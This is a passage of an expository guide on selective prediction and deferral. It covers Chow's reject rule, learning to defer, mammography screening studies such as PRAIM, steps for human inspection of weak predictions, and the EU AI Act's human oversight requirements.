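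In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), which covers models that predict students' answers, the abstention rate was between 19% and 22% for every gender but rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger school years to 22–29% in the older ones. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) found a similar pattern in hospital patients. When the model could withhold uncertain predictions, its selective AUROC was 0.83 for men and 0.84 for women, but 0.72 for patients aged 18 to 45 and 0.86 for those over 60. Checking results only by sex can therefore miss differences by age. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticises the usual practice of checking only broad groups, because it can miss gaps between smaller ones.

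Using one cutoff for everybody may be part of the problem. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined 117 chest X-ray models. With a shared decision threshold, the false-positive rate differed significantly by race in all 117, while the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, differed significantly in only 40. These thresholds were for reporting disease, so the result does not carry over directly to flags, but it suggests comparing groups at the cutoff in use by counting both the predictions flagged as weak and the errors among accepted predictions. Separate cutoffs can even out the abstention rates, but they require knowing which group each new input belongs to.

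## Withholding the prediction and passing the case to a person

The most cautious response to a prediction flagged as weak is deferral, in which the system withholds the prediction and a person decides the case from the input alone. If the system instead issues a wrong prediction, whoever uses it has no particular reason to check it. Deferral also directs people's time to the cases where they can correct the most errors. In the 10,000-input example, a reviewer would find an error in one of every 20 predictions picked at random, but in more than one of every four weak ones.

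Deferral can make even a mediocre model useful. A model that is worse than people on average may still be better than them on the easier cases, and an operator can let it decide only those.

The price is the reviewer's time, so whether deferral is worthwhile depends on how much a review costs compared with a mistake.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow published the standard answer in 1970, for pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it. Let r be the probability that a prediction is wrong, and suppose a correct prediction costs nothing. Using the prediction then has an expected cost of r × (cost of an error), while rejecting it costs the same whether or not it was right. The rule is to reject when

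r × cost of an error > cost of rejection

or, equivalently, when

r > cost of rejection / cost of an error

This rule picks the action with the lower expected loss for each input. Since the choice on one input does not affect the loss on any other, no rule that uses the same information can have a lower expected total loss.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the two-class case. If a rejection is 0.2 times as bad as an error, the system should predict "positive" when the probability of the positive class is above 0.8, predict "negative" when it is below 0.2, and reject anything in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so the system only needs to know which side of each threshold the probability is on. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) points out that, with two classes, a rejection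 must also be less than half as bad as an error, because otherwise rejecting would be no better than guessing at random.

According to the survey, Chow's rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are inexact estimates, as they are in practice. The rule compares each score with a fixed cutoff, so it would accept many predictions it should reject from an overconfident network such as Gogulapati's. The user can recalibrate the scores, or try several cutoffs on labelled examples and keep the one with the lowest total loss from errors and rejections.

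### What a review is worth in the example

Suppose a review costs 1 and always gives the right answer. The table shows the total daily cost of reviews and remaining errors for the 10,000 inputs.

| Cost of an error | Review nothing | Review weak predictions | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,500 | 1,750 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 4,300 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 50,000 | 16,300 | 10,000 |

If an error is as bad as 20 reviews, review is worthwhile when the error rate is above 1/20, or 5%. Weak predictions are wrong 27% of the time and strong ones 1.7%, so only the weak ones should go to a person. If an error is as bad as 100 reviews, the threshold is 1% and every prediction should go to a person. If an error is only as bad as 3 reviews, the threshold is 33% and the user should accept even the weak predictions.

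With this flag, reviewing only the weak predictions is the best policy when an error costs about 3.7 to 58 times as much as a review. Outside that range, the flag makes no difference to the decision. A rough estimate of this cost ratio is therefore worth making before anyone spends money on a better flag.

If each prediction has a calibrated score, a user can apply the rule case by case instead of treating all 1,300 weak predictions alike. The risk-coverage curve shows the error rate among the predictions the user keeps.

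### When some errors cost more than others

In many applications a missed problem is far worse than a false alarm. Yu, Liu and Zhang studied such a case in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026). Their model uses weather and river-flow data to predict whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C on a given day. Water that warm can harm salmon. They set illustrative penalties of 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review.

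If the model predicts a safe day, the only possible error is a miss, so the threshold for review is 1/100. If it predicts a warm day, the only possible error is a false alarm, so the threshold is 1/3. A single cutoff would be wrong for at least one kind of prediction.

When reviewers have time for only some of the cases, they should take those with the largest expected saving:

saving = r × cost of that error − cost of review

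A predicted safe day with a 5% chance of error gives a saving of 4, while a predicted warm day with a 40% chance gives a saving of 0.2. A reviewer who sorted cases by chance of error would start with the warm day, even though the safe day gives the larger saving.

On 1,208 test days, Chow's rule with the model's own confidence had a cost of 0.416 per day and sent 31% of days to review. Yu and colleagues also trained a separate model to estimate the risk of error from six groups of uncertainty signals. It ranked errors slightly better than confidence did (AUROC 0.889 against 0.869), but had a higher cost of 0.567 per day and sent 44% of days to review. The separate model had to estimate risks close to the 1% threshold from 1,195 examples, only about 100 of them errors. It had a lower cost than plain confidence for six of 12 other prediction models.

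Lowering the threshold at which the model declared a warm day was one of the cheaper policies, and it needed no reviewers. Acting on the model's unaltered predictions cost about 2.6 per day, and the lower threshold reduced that to 0.596. If one kind of error costs an operator much more than the other, the operator should try adjusting the threshold before paying for reviews.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

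Reviewers can also be wrong, and an error costs the same whoever makes it. If a reviewer is right with probability a, the rule of Yu and colleagues becomes: defer when

r × cost of the model's error > cost of review + (1 − a) × expected cost of a reviewer's error

If all errors cost the same, this simplifies to

r > (cost of review / cost of an error) + (1 − a)

In the shared example, with an error cost of 20 and a reviewer who is right 95% of the time, the threshold rises from 5% to 10%, and weak predictions still go to the reviewer. If the reviewer is right only 75% of the time, the threshold is 30%, and weak predictions no longer go to the reviewer.

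Reviewer mistakes also weaken the case for reviewing everything when an error costs 100. If the reviewer is right 99% of the time, review is worthwhile only when the model's chance of error is above 2%, so strong predictions should stay with the model. Reviewing them is worthwhile only if the reviewer is right on more than about 99.3% of them.

Yu and colleagues also give a break-even condition for accuracy alone. Deferral raises overall accuracy only if reviewers are right more often than the model on the deferred cases. In the example, the model is right on 73% of its weak predictions. A reviewer who is right on 90% of them would get 1,170 of the 1,300 right instead of 950, raising overall accuracy from 95% to 97.2%. If the reviewer handled all 10,000 inputs with the same accuracy, overall accuracy would fall to 90%. Comparing the reviewer's accuracy with the model's overall accuracy would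 therefore miss the benefit of deferring only the weak predictions.

On the Columbia River, the break-even accuracy for reviewers was much higher, at 93%, because misses carried such a heavy penalty that the policy based on the separate risk estimate deferred many days on which the model was right. Simulated reviewers who were 90% accurate lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while those who were 95% accurate raised it to 93.6%. With reviewers who were only 70% accurate, a version of the policy that allowed for their mistakes had a penalty of 1.563 per day, compared with 2.6 for unaltered predictions, even though accuracy fell to 84%. Adjusting the threshold without using reviewers gave a far lower penalty of 0.596.

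These simulated reviewers were equally accurate on every kind of case. Real reviewers may struggle with the same inputs as the model, so a user should measure reviewers' accuracy on deferred cases rather than ordinary cases.

Deferral by confidence can also fail on new data. When Yu and colleagues applied the model to ten other river stations, it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, yet Chow's rule deferred only 8% to 36% of them. A separate check for unfamiliar inputs flagged every day at every station, so reviewers would have had to decide them all. Doing so gave the lowest loss at eight stations, but only if the reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time.

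### Learning to defer

Chow's rule does not account for which cases a particular reviewer is good at. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right on each of two inputs, while the reviewer has a 95% chance on the first and a 60% chance on the second. Chow's rule defers both or neither, although deferring the second would make an error more likely.

Learning to defer is a family of methods that train a system to choose between the model and the person. The training data must contain, for each input, the true label and the person's answer. The system consists of a predictor and a rejector, which decides who handles each case. For one training example, a typical loss (the quantity that training tries to minimise) is

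loss = (1 − d) × [model wrong] + d × ([person wrong] + fee)

Here d is 1 if the system defers and 0 otherwise, and each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The fee is the penalty for asking the person. If the fee is 0.05, the loss from deferring is 0.05 when the person is right and 1.05 when the person is wrong.

Small adjustments to a network usually leave this loss unchanged, so training cannot minimise it directly. Developers minimise a smooth substitute instead, and much of the theory consists of proofs that a low value of the substitute also means a low value of the original. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists substitutes with this property for one expert and for several. When a developer trains the predictor and rejector together, the predictor can specialise in the cases that people handle badly. A user who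 has bought a finished model cannot train the two together, but some of the listed methods train only the rejector and leave the predictor unchanged.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested one method on CIFAR-10 images with human labels. The experimenters pooled the labels into three groups, treated each as one expert, and added noise so that each expert was knowledgeable about only some of the ten classes. The system learned to send images to suitable experts, and those it chose were substantially more accurate than the experts in a comparison system that deferred low-confidence images to randomly chosen experts. The differences in expertise were artificial, so the experiment shows only that the method can find such differences where they exist.

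The main practical obstacle is the need for recorded human answers. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) also assumes that the mix of inputs stays the same after deployment, and notes that changes in the experts' behaviour would need a different model. Reviewers gain experience, get tired and change jobs. Researchers have begun to work on this problem, for example in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026).

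In the Columbia River test, two simplified versions of learning to defer cost 1.048 and 1.310 per day, compared with 0.416 for Chow's rule. Both versions kept the predictor fixed and learned from 707 examples with simulated reviewers, so the test did not cover full joint training. The setup does resemble that of a user with a purchased model and few labels, who would do better to start with a simple confidence cutoff.

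### A small example from brain scans

In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), Sharma tested deferral with two networks that classified brain MRI images as one of three tumour types or "no tumour". Each network processed every image 20 times, with random parts of the network switched off each time. Sharma averaged the resulting probabilities and used the entropy of the average as the uncertainty score.

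On 1,112 test images, the two networks were right 96.2% and 96.4% of the time. Deferring the 5% of images with the highest entropy raised accuracy on the rest to 98.0% for both. These figures imply that the roughly 56 deferred images included about 20 of each network's roughly 40 errors, so the networks were right on a little under two thirds of the deferred images. A radiologist would have to do better than that for deferral to raise overall accuracy, but no radiologist read the deferred images in the study.

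The images came from a public collection with no record of the hospitals or scanners, and a third of them were near-duplicates of others. An earlier version of the study split the images at random, which put near-duplicates in both the training and test sets, and reported 98.9% accuracy. This split inflated accuracy by more than deferral improved it.

### Decision referral in breast screening

Much larger tests come from breast screening, where most scans are normal and many programmes are short of radiologists. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed a form of deferral called decision referral. The software scores each examination from 0 to 1 and compares the score with two thresholds. It classifies examinations below the lower threshold as normal and those above the upper threshold as suspicious. It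 refers the rest to a radiologist without showing a prediction.

The team chose the thresholds on a separate set of past examinations, so that 97% of cancers scored above the lower threshold and 98% of normal examinations scored below the upper one. They then simulated the policy on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two German screening sites that had not contributed training data.

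| | Cancers identified | Normal examinations identified |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The software did worse than a single radiologist when it had to decide every case, but the two together did better than either alone. Its AUROC was 0.982 on the examinations it decided itself rather than passing to a radiologist, compared with 0.951 on all examinations. It correctly classified 63% of the examinations as normal without a radiologist. This is probably the best evidence for the view that a system should issue only the predictions it can support.

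The study was a simulation based on old records. Leibig and colleagues assumed that radiologists would accept every confident classification, including the wrong ones. The data contained only cancers that the screening programme had found, so the software's measured performance could not reflect whether it would find or miss cancers that both human readers had missed. Vara, the company that makes the software, funded the study.

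*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a similar retrospective test by Dutch researchers. They used half of 41,469 examinations to set the thresholds and the other half to evaluate them. The software decided the 38% of examinations on which its predictions were certain, and two radiologists read the rest. The cancer detection rate was 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7 under ordinary double reading, and the recall rate also barely changed. The software's AUROC was 0.96 when its predictions were certain and 0.87 when they were not. Under this policy, software alone would order 19% of the recalls, and most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their scan.

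### Decision referral in use: the PRAIM study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study of decision referral in everyday screening. The study followed 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. In the German programme, two radiologists read each examination independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague and recall the woman for further tests if the suspicion remains.

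Vara's software sorted the examinations into three groups. It tagged some as normal in the radiologist's list of cases. For a few very suspicious ones, a "safety net" alert appeared only if the radiologist, reading the scan without help, judged it unsuspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. For the remaining examinations, the software gave no prediction.

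| Software's classification | Share of examinations | Median reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 56.7% | 16 seconds |
| No prediction | about 42% | 30 seconds |
| Suspicious | 1.5% | 99 seconds |

Eisemann and colleagues could measure reading times only for examinations read with the software. Radiologists spent the least time on the ones tagged as normal, which is the aim of the policy, but we can't tell from the times whether 16 seconds was enough.

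The study compared 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the software with 201,079 for whom neither did. After statistical adjustment, radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%).

| Per 1,000 women | With software, unadjusted | Without, unadjusted | With software, adjusted | Without, adjusted |
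|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubled the difference in cancers found and turned a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. It was necessary because women were not randomly assigned to the groups. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination after they could see the "normal" tag. Some read all the examinations tagged normal with Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because it had better tools for suspicious cases. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan.

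The analysis adjusted for the software's classification and for which radiologists had read the scan. Several alternative analyses gave similar results, and a check with a placebo in place of the software found almost no effect. These checks make the finding credible, but it is less secure than the result of a randomised trial would be.

In PRAIM, the safety net appeared 2,233 times, and radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of those cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. These diagnoses came from the software's confident predictions. For examinations with no prediction, radiologists did the same job as before. PRAIM therefore supports showing confident predictions and withholding the others, but it does not show that withholding by itself found more cancers.

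More than half of the increase, 0.6 of the extra 1.0 per 1,000, was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer confined to the milk ducts that does not always become dangerous. Some of these women may have received treatment they did not need. Only follow-up can show whether the software also reduced the number of cancers that appear between screenings.

According to the disclosures in *PRAIM Studie*, the journal version of the article, Vara funded the study and helped design it, interpret the data and write the article. Three of the authors were Vara employees with stock options, and five others were Vara customers who took part as radiologists.

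### Leaving the normal scans unread

In PRAIM, people still read every scan. Eisemann and colleagues then recalculated the results as if no one had read the examinations tagged as normal. Reading work would have fallen by 56.7%, and cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software. Only 20 of the 1,679 cancers found in the software group came from examinations tagged as normal.

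This calculation cannot include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, and the tag may have made such misses more likely. Radiologists using the software found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 examinations tagged as normal. In the comparison group, the software classified examinations in the same way, but radiologists submitted their reports without its viewer and found 2.3 cancers per 10,000 examinations classified as normal. These rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and the groups were not randomly assigned, so the difference is a reason for further study rather than evidence of harm.

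A Spanish trial has since tested the policy directly. It ran ordinary double reading and a partly automated procedure in parallel on the same 31,301 women. In the automated procedure, software classified low-risk scans as normal, and two radiologists read the others with its help. According to the summary on cancer.fr, this reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that cancer detection rose by 15%, but recalls rose by nearly the same proportion.

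The Swedish MASAI trial, which did assign women at random, used one radiologist for low-risk scans and two for high-risk ones. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that, over two years, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the software group developed a cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the control group. The difference was not statistically significant. Both trials divided the work by predicted risk of cancer rather than by the uncertainty of the prediction, so a scan that the software confidently classified as suspicious still went to two radiologists.

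## Showing the prediction with a warning and inspecting it

The alternative to deferral is to show the model's answer, warn that it is weak, and have somebody inspect it together with the input. Deferral hides the answer from the person who decides the case.

The best argument for showing weak predictions is that they are usually right, 73% of the time in the shared example. If the model is choosing among ten species, an answer that reliable greatly narrows the choice, while a reviewer who never sees it has to consider all ten. Software can also remain informative on hard cases. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, the software's AUROC was 0.88 in cases the study classed as ambiguous and 0.86 overall. But radiologists who saw its interpretations improved only from 0.830 to 0.840, so they seem to have made little use of them.

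A rough calculation shows what a second opinion could be worth. Suppose each case has two possible answers, and a reviewer who is right on 90% of weak cases decides each one before seeing the prediction. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the day's 1,300 weak cases divide as follows:

| | Cases | Reviewer wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer and model agree | 890 | 35 | 3.9% |
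| Reviewer and model disagree | 410 | 95 | 23% |

A second look at the 410 disagreements would cover 95 of the reviewer's 130 mistakes. Under pure deferral, nobody would know which 410 cases to look at again. In practice, the model and the reviewer tend to make mistakes on the same cases, and the benefit shrinks as this overlap grows. A wrong prediction can also mislead a reviewer who sees it before judging the case. In the German screening study, the safety net appeared only after the radiologist had judged the scan.

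The user also has information that the model never received. A ranger may know somebody moved the camera yesterday, and a doctor knows why the patient came in. *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports interviews with 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand about software that reads chest X-rays. One radiologist warned that software without clinical context could mislead on tuberculosis. Others said they had learned which findings the software often got wrong, and checked those again.

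### The steps of an inspection

The reasons a prediction can be weak provide a workable sequence of steps for inspecting it. The sequence is based on common sense and hasn't been tested as a protocol. The first steps take seconds and may settle the case.

1. Look at the raw input for blur, glare, missing data, or an object hidden behind another. Many systems shrink or crop an image before the model processes it, so the inspector should open the original.
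2. Compare it with the inputs just before and after. The next frame may show the animal's head, and a run of similar flags may point to a dirty lens.
3. Look for evidence the model did not use, such as an earlier record, a second sensor, or somebody who was there.
4. List the other plausible answers and ask what would tell them apart. The right answer may not be among the model's classes at all.
5. Decide and record. The inspector can accept the prediction, correct it, or leave the case open and pass it on. The record should contain the prediction, the final answer and the reason.

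The records have a second use, because they supply the true answers that the user needs to estimate how often weak predictions are wrong.

Many flags do not show whether the input is ambiguous or unfamiliar, or the prediction is merely fragile. The inspector can often tell after the first two steps, and should use the answer to decide where to spend the remaining time.

| What the inspector finds | Likely reason for the flag | What usually helps |
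|---|---|---|
| The input is unclear to a person too | Ambiguous input | Evidence from elsewhere (step 3) |
| The input is clear but unlike earlier ones | Unfamiliar input | Checking recent inputs and the list of classes (steps 2 and 4) |
| The input is clear and ordinary | Fragile prediction | A cleaner copy or the next frame (step 2) |

For step 4, the model's second choice is a convenient place to start, but the model's list of alternatives can omit the right answer. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested three OpenAI models on a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and the model has to find it among 24. When they added pieces that looked like the right one, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but the uncertainty the models reported barely changed. The model often moved its main guess to one of the lookalikes and stayed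 about as confident as before, instead of spreading its probability over them. An inspector should therefore use the input to list alternatives before looking at the model's list.

### A smudged dose on a medication list

Document processing suits this approach because one page contains many predictions, of which only a few may be in doubt. Suppose a clinic scans a list of 12 drugs, and software extracts four fields for each, 48 in all. If each field is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the whole page is right only 62% of the time. Flagging individual fields instead of the whole page lets the reviewer check just the doubtful ones rather than all 48.

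*From extraction to action* (Filcik, 2026) describes a Microsoft service that gives the value extracted for each field a confidence score between 0 and 1. A separate model produces this score, because language models tend to score their own answers too high. The service also links each value to the part of the page that supports it, so the reviewer doesn't have to search.

According to Filcik, an insurer that used these scores and links to direct its reviewers cut its human review workload by nearly half. This figure comes from the vendor and doesn't measure how many errors got through. Filcik attributes the result to calibrating the scores on representative documents rather than to choosing one good threshold.

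Suppose the software reads one line of the list as 25 micrograms of levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, and flags that reading as weak. The reviewer follows the link and sees a dark smudge just left of the 2. It could hide a 1, which would make the dose 125 micrograms.

The reviewer next looks at the pages scanned before and after. If they had the same smudge in the same place, the scanner glass would be dirty, and the whole batch would need rescanning. They are clean, so the smudge is on the paper and a new scan is unlikely to help.

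The clinic also has a pharmacy record, which the software never received, and it lists 125 micrograms. From the page alone, the reviewer thought 25 somewhat likelier, at 60%. Suppose the record would show 125 in 90% of cases if the true dose is 125, and in 5% if it is 25, for example because a doctor has recently lowered the dose. Then by Bayes' rule:

odds of 125 against 25 = (0.40 × 0.90) / (0.60 × 0.05) = 12

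The probability that the dose is 125 is now 92%. Both doses are common tablet strengths, so either is plausible, and an 8% chance of a fivefold error is too high for a drug. The reviewer phones the prescriber, who confirms 125, then corrects the field and records the smudge as the cause. If nobody had answered, the reviewer should have left the dose as an open query rather than entering the more likely number.

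The inspection needed the original page, the neighbouring pages, the pharmacy record and a telephone. A reviewer who had only the extracted text and an "uncertain" label could have done little more than guess.

### A mammography study with three zones

*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on a study of such warnings that researchers presented at the December 2026 conference of the Radiological Society of North America. Ordinary mammography software scores the likelihood of cancer without indicating how reliable the score is. The researchers added three zones: a rule-in zone, where positive predictions are reliable; a rule-out zone, where negative predictions are reliable; and an uncertain zone, where the system suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment.

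Sensitivity is the share of cancers that readers identified, and negative predictive value is the share of the cases they judged negative that had no cancer.

| | No software | Standard software | Software with zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 93% or 95% |
| Negative predictive value | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

Hall gives the last sensitivity figure as 95% in the article but 93% in its summary. Specificity (the share of cancer-free cases that readers judged negative), positive predictive value and overall AUC did not differ significantly.

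Readers missed far fewer cancers, with no clear rise in false alarms. Specificity may still have fallen, though, because a small study can fail to detect a real drop. Hall does not give the number of readers or cases, and Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, said larger reader studies are needed.

The negative predictive values also reveal something about the cases. For any test,

odds of cancer after a negative reading = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity × odds of cancer before

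If unassisted readers' specificity was anywhere between 70% and 90%, their other figures imply that about half the study's cases were cancers. In ordinary screening, about six in 1,000 are, and Imaging Technology News (2025) reported that radiologists reading digital mammograms there had a negative predictive value of 99.9% and a specificity of 93.3%. At that specificity and cancer rate, raising sensitivity from 61.7% to 95% would raise the negative predictive value only from 99.75% to 99.97%. The study's 28-point gain in negative predictive value would therefore not carry over to a screening clinic, although the fall in missed cancers would be just as valuable.

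The results also do not show which zone helped. Readers may have made better use of the software where it was reliable, or paid closer attention where it was not. The advice in the uncertain zone is close to deferral, so the study offers only limited support for relying on weak predictions.

### Hedged answers in a puzzle task

Poelitz and colleagues separated these effects more cleanly in an experiment with 210 people. Each participant read recorded conversations in which a person described a puzzle piece and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, chose one and replied. Participants took the role of the person describing the piece and could see the target pattern but, in most conditions, not the piece the model had placed. They judged whether the choice was right and said whether they would accept it. The model was right about 36% of the time.

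Each participant saw one of five versions of the same conversations. A hedge is an added remark that expresses uncertainty.

| What participants saw | Accepted correct choices | Accepted wrong choices | Smoothness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 4.08 |
| Original message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 3.38 |
| Description, with hedges on wrong choices only | 74% | 36% | 3.29 |
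| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 3.33 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 3.00 |

With the original message, participants could not tell correct choices from incorrect ones. About half of the improvement between the first and third rows came from a precise description of the chosen piece, without any warning. The description let participants compare the choice with the pattern they could see.

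The well-placed hedges improved decisions further, but no deployed system could produce them, because the experimenters used the right answers to place them. They put hedges on about half of the wrong choices and none of the correct ones. In a more realistic version, a hedge appeared whenever the model's reported uncertainty passed a threshold. About 69% of those hedges fell on wrong choices, but about 64% of all choices were wrong, so the likelihood ratio was only about 1.3.

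Participants still reacted to these poorly placed hedges. When a hedge appeared on a correct choice, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. When the model was wrong and no hedge appeared, acceptance rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, perhaps because participants took the missing hedge as reassurance. Overall, the realistic hedges did no better than the description alone, and none of the differences between those two versions was statistically significant. A warning is therefore worth showing only if the flag behind it has a good likelihood ratio.

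Participants made their worst decisions with the original message, accepting 78% of the wrong choices, but they also rated that version as the smoothest. Most of the drop in smoothness ratings came with the description rather than the hedges. An operator who chose a version by user satisfaction would therefore have picked the original message.

The experiment measured what people said they would do. Their decisions did not change the conversation, and nobody could ask the model a question and get a reply. In a separate test on recorded turns, the three models rarely asked for clarification. With the pieces shown as images, the rate ranged from 3.5% of instructions for GPT-4.1 to 16.7% for GPT-5.

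### Highlighting doubtful words and lines

Uncertainty highlighting marks individual words in a text, or lines in a program, that are scored as unreliable. In a long answer, this shows the reader where to look, which a single warning at the top does not.

Because most words and lines are correct, false alarms add up quickly. Suppose a program has 200 lines, four of them wrong, and a highlighter has the same error-catching and false-alarm rates as the flag in the shared example. On average, it would mark about three of the wrong lines and 20 of the correct ones, so only about one highlighted line in eight would be wrong. Checking just the highlighted lines may still take less time than reading all 200 closely, but it would miss about one wrong line.

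A warning's usefulness also depends on the score behind it. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes, and a developer can easily highlight the tokens with low probabilities. In the puzzle recordings, GPT-4.1 gave its chosen pieces an average probability of 97%, but only 53% of the choices were right. With an average that high, at most about 14% of the choices could have had a probability below 80%, so highlighting those would have missed at least two thirds of the errors.

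Rescaling the probabilities lowered their average to 53% but did not improve the ranking (AUROC was 0.62, compared with 0.64 before). Asking the model in a separate request how likely each piece was gave an AUROC of 0.65. Any of these scores would have marked many correct choices along with the wrong ones. Highlighting is more promising where evidence from outside the model can support it, such as a failed test for a line of code or a missing source for a statement.

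### What radiologists ask to see

The radiologists in Thailand and the AI experts wanted the software to show the basis of a finding and the software's limits. The radiologists did not ask for a full account of how it works. One called a heat map and confidence levels the most useful information, and another asked developers not to clutter the screen. An AI expert wanted to know which diseases the training data had covered, which would help an inspector recognise a case outside that data.

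The interviews recorded preferences and did not test whether any of the features improved diagnosis. One radiologist said, "I trust it more when it shows confidence levels," but more trust helps only if the levels are accurate. Heat maps need similar caution, since a signal drawn from them weakened the error detector of Chapagai and colleagues in Hanoi.

The requests do agree with the puzzle experiment on one point, that people can make better use of a prediction if they see what it refers to and can compare it with something they know. A useful display for a weak prediction would therefore show the original input, the part the prediction concerns, the closest alternatives, and the error rate among past predictions with the same flag. The reviewer also needs a way to report mistakes. One AI expert called such feedback essential because "otherwise, errors persist".

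### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

European law will require the providers of some systems to make this kind of inspection possible. The EU AI Act sets stricter rules for high-risk systems, including many used in employment, credit and medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current official text, a provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables its human overseers to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

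- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output (automation bias);
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

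Article 14 does not require a flag on individual predictions or specify how long an inspection should take. A flag can help overseers meet the first and third points if they know what it measures. The fourth point concerns authority, and even a good warning does not let a reviewer override a prediction if the screen offers only a "confirm" button.

For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

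The organisation that uses the system also has duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*, which requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For the medication list, that would plausibly mean a reviewer who can read a prescription, open the pharmacy record and hold back an entry until somebody confirms the dose.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, lists human oversight among the postponed obligations. For high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

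## Having machines check the case first

A reviewer who spends one minute on each of the 1,300 weak predictions in the shared example needs nearly 22 hours a day. A second machine check that takes 35 milliseconds per case processes them all in about 45 seconds, and a second query to a language model usually costs cents or less. If such a check settles half of the weak cases, reviewers have twice as long for each of the rest.

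A machine check also works when nobody is on duty. *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment*, by Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, says that human involvement is ideal but people are not always available, so a system needs an automatic way to respond to its own alarms.

The check has to separate the weak predictions that are safe enough to use from those that still need a person. It can make some mistakes, but its value depends on how many errors remain among the predictions it clears.

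### Capturing the input again

The simplest check is to get a second input of the same thing, such as another photograph, the next frame of video or a fresh scan. The system runs the model on the new input and compares the two predictions. If the first was weak because of motion blur or a passing headlight, the second may be strong. Many trail cameras take several pictures each time something triggers them, so a second input often already exists.

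A new capture can contain information that the first one lacked, unlike a rotated or brightened copy, which is made entirely from the original. However, if the lens is dirty, a second photograph will show the same dirt.

### Altered copies and a majority answer

In test-time augmentation, the system makes several altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and combines the predictions. It can take the most common label (voting) or average the class probabilities. The black-box detector of 2020 made similar copies, but used them to flag the input rather than to choose an answer. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that, in small models that process both images and text, averaging consistently beat voting, which discards how confident each prediction was.

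The copies are needed only for doubtful inputs. *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (2026) studied large models trained on microscope images of tissue, which have no right way up. The experimenters made copies using all eight combinations of quarter turns and mirror images, but only when the entropy of the original prediction was above a threshold. At one setting, 46% of the images were processed this way, and accuracy rose by 0.50 percentage points, as much as when every image was.

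Half a point is a small gain, and the copies also introduced some errors. Among images whose label changed, the entropy and margin of the original prediction barely distinguished corrections from new mistakes (AUROC of about 0.56). A user should therefore treat a changed label as a reason for further doubt rather than a correction.

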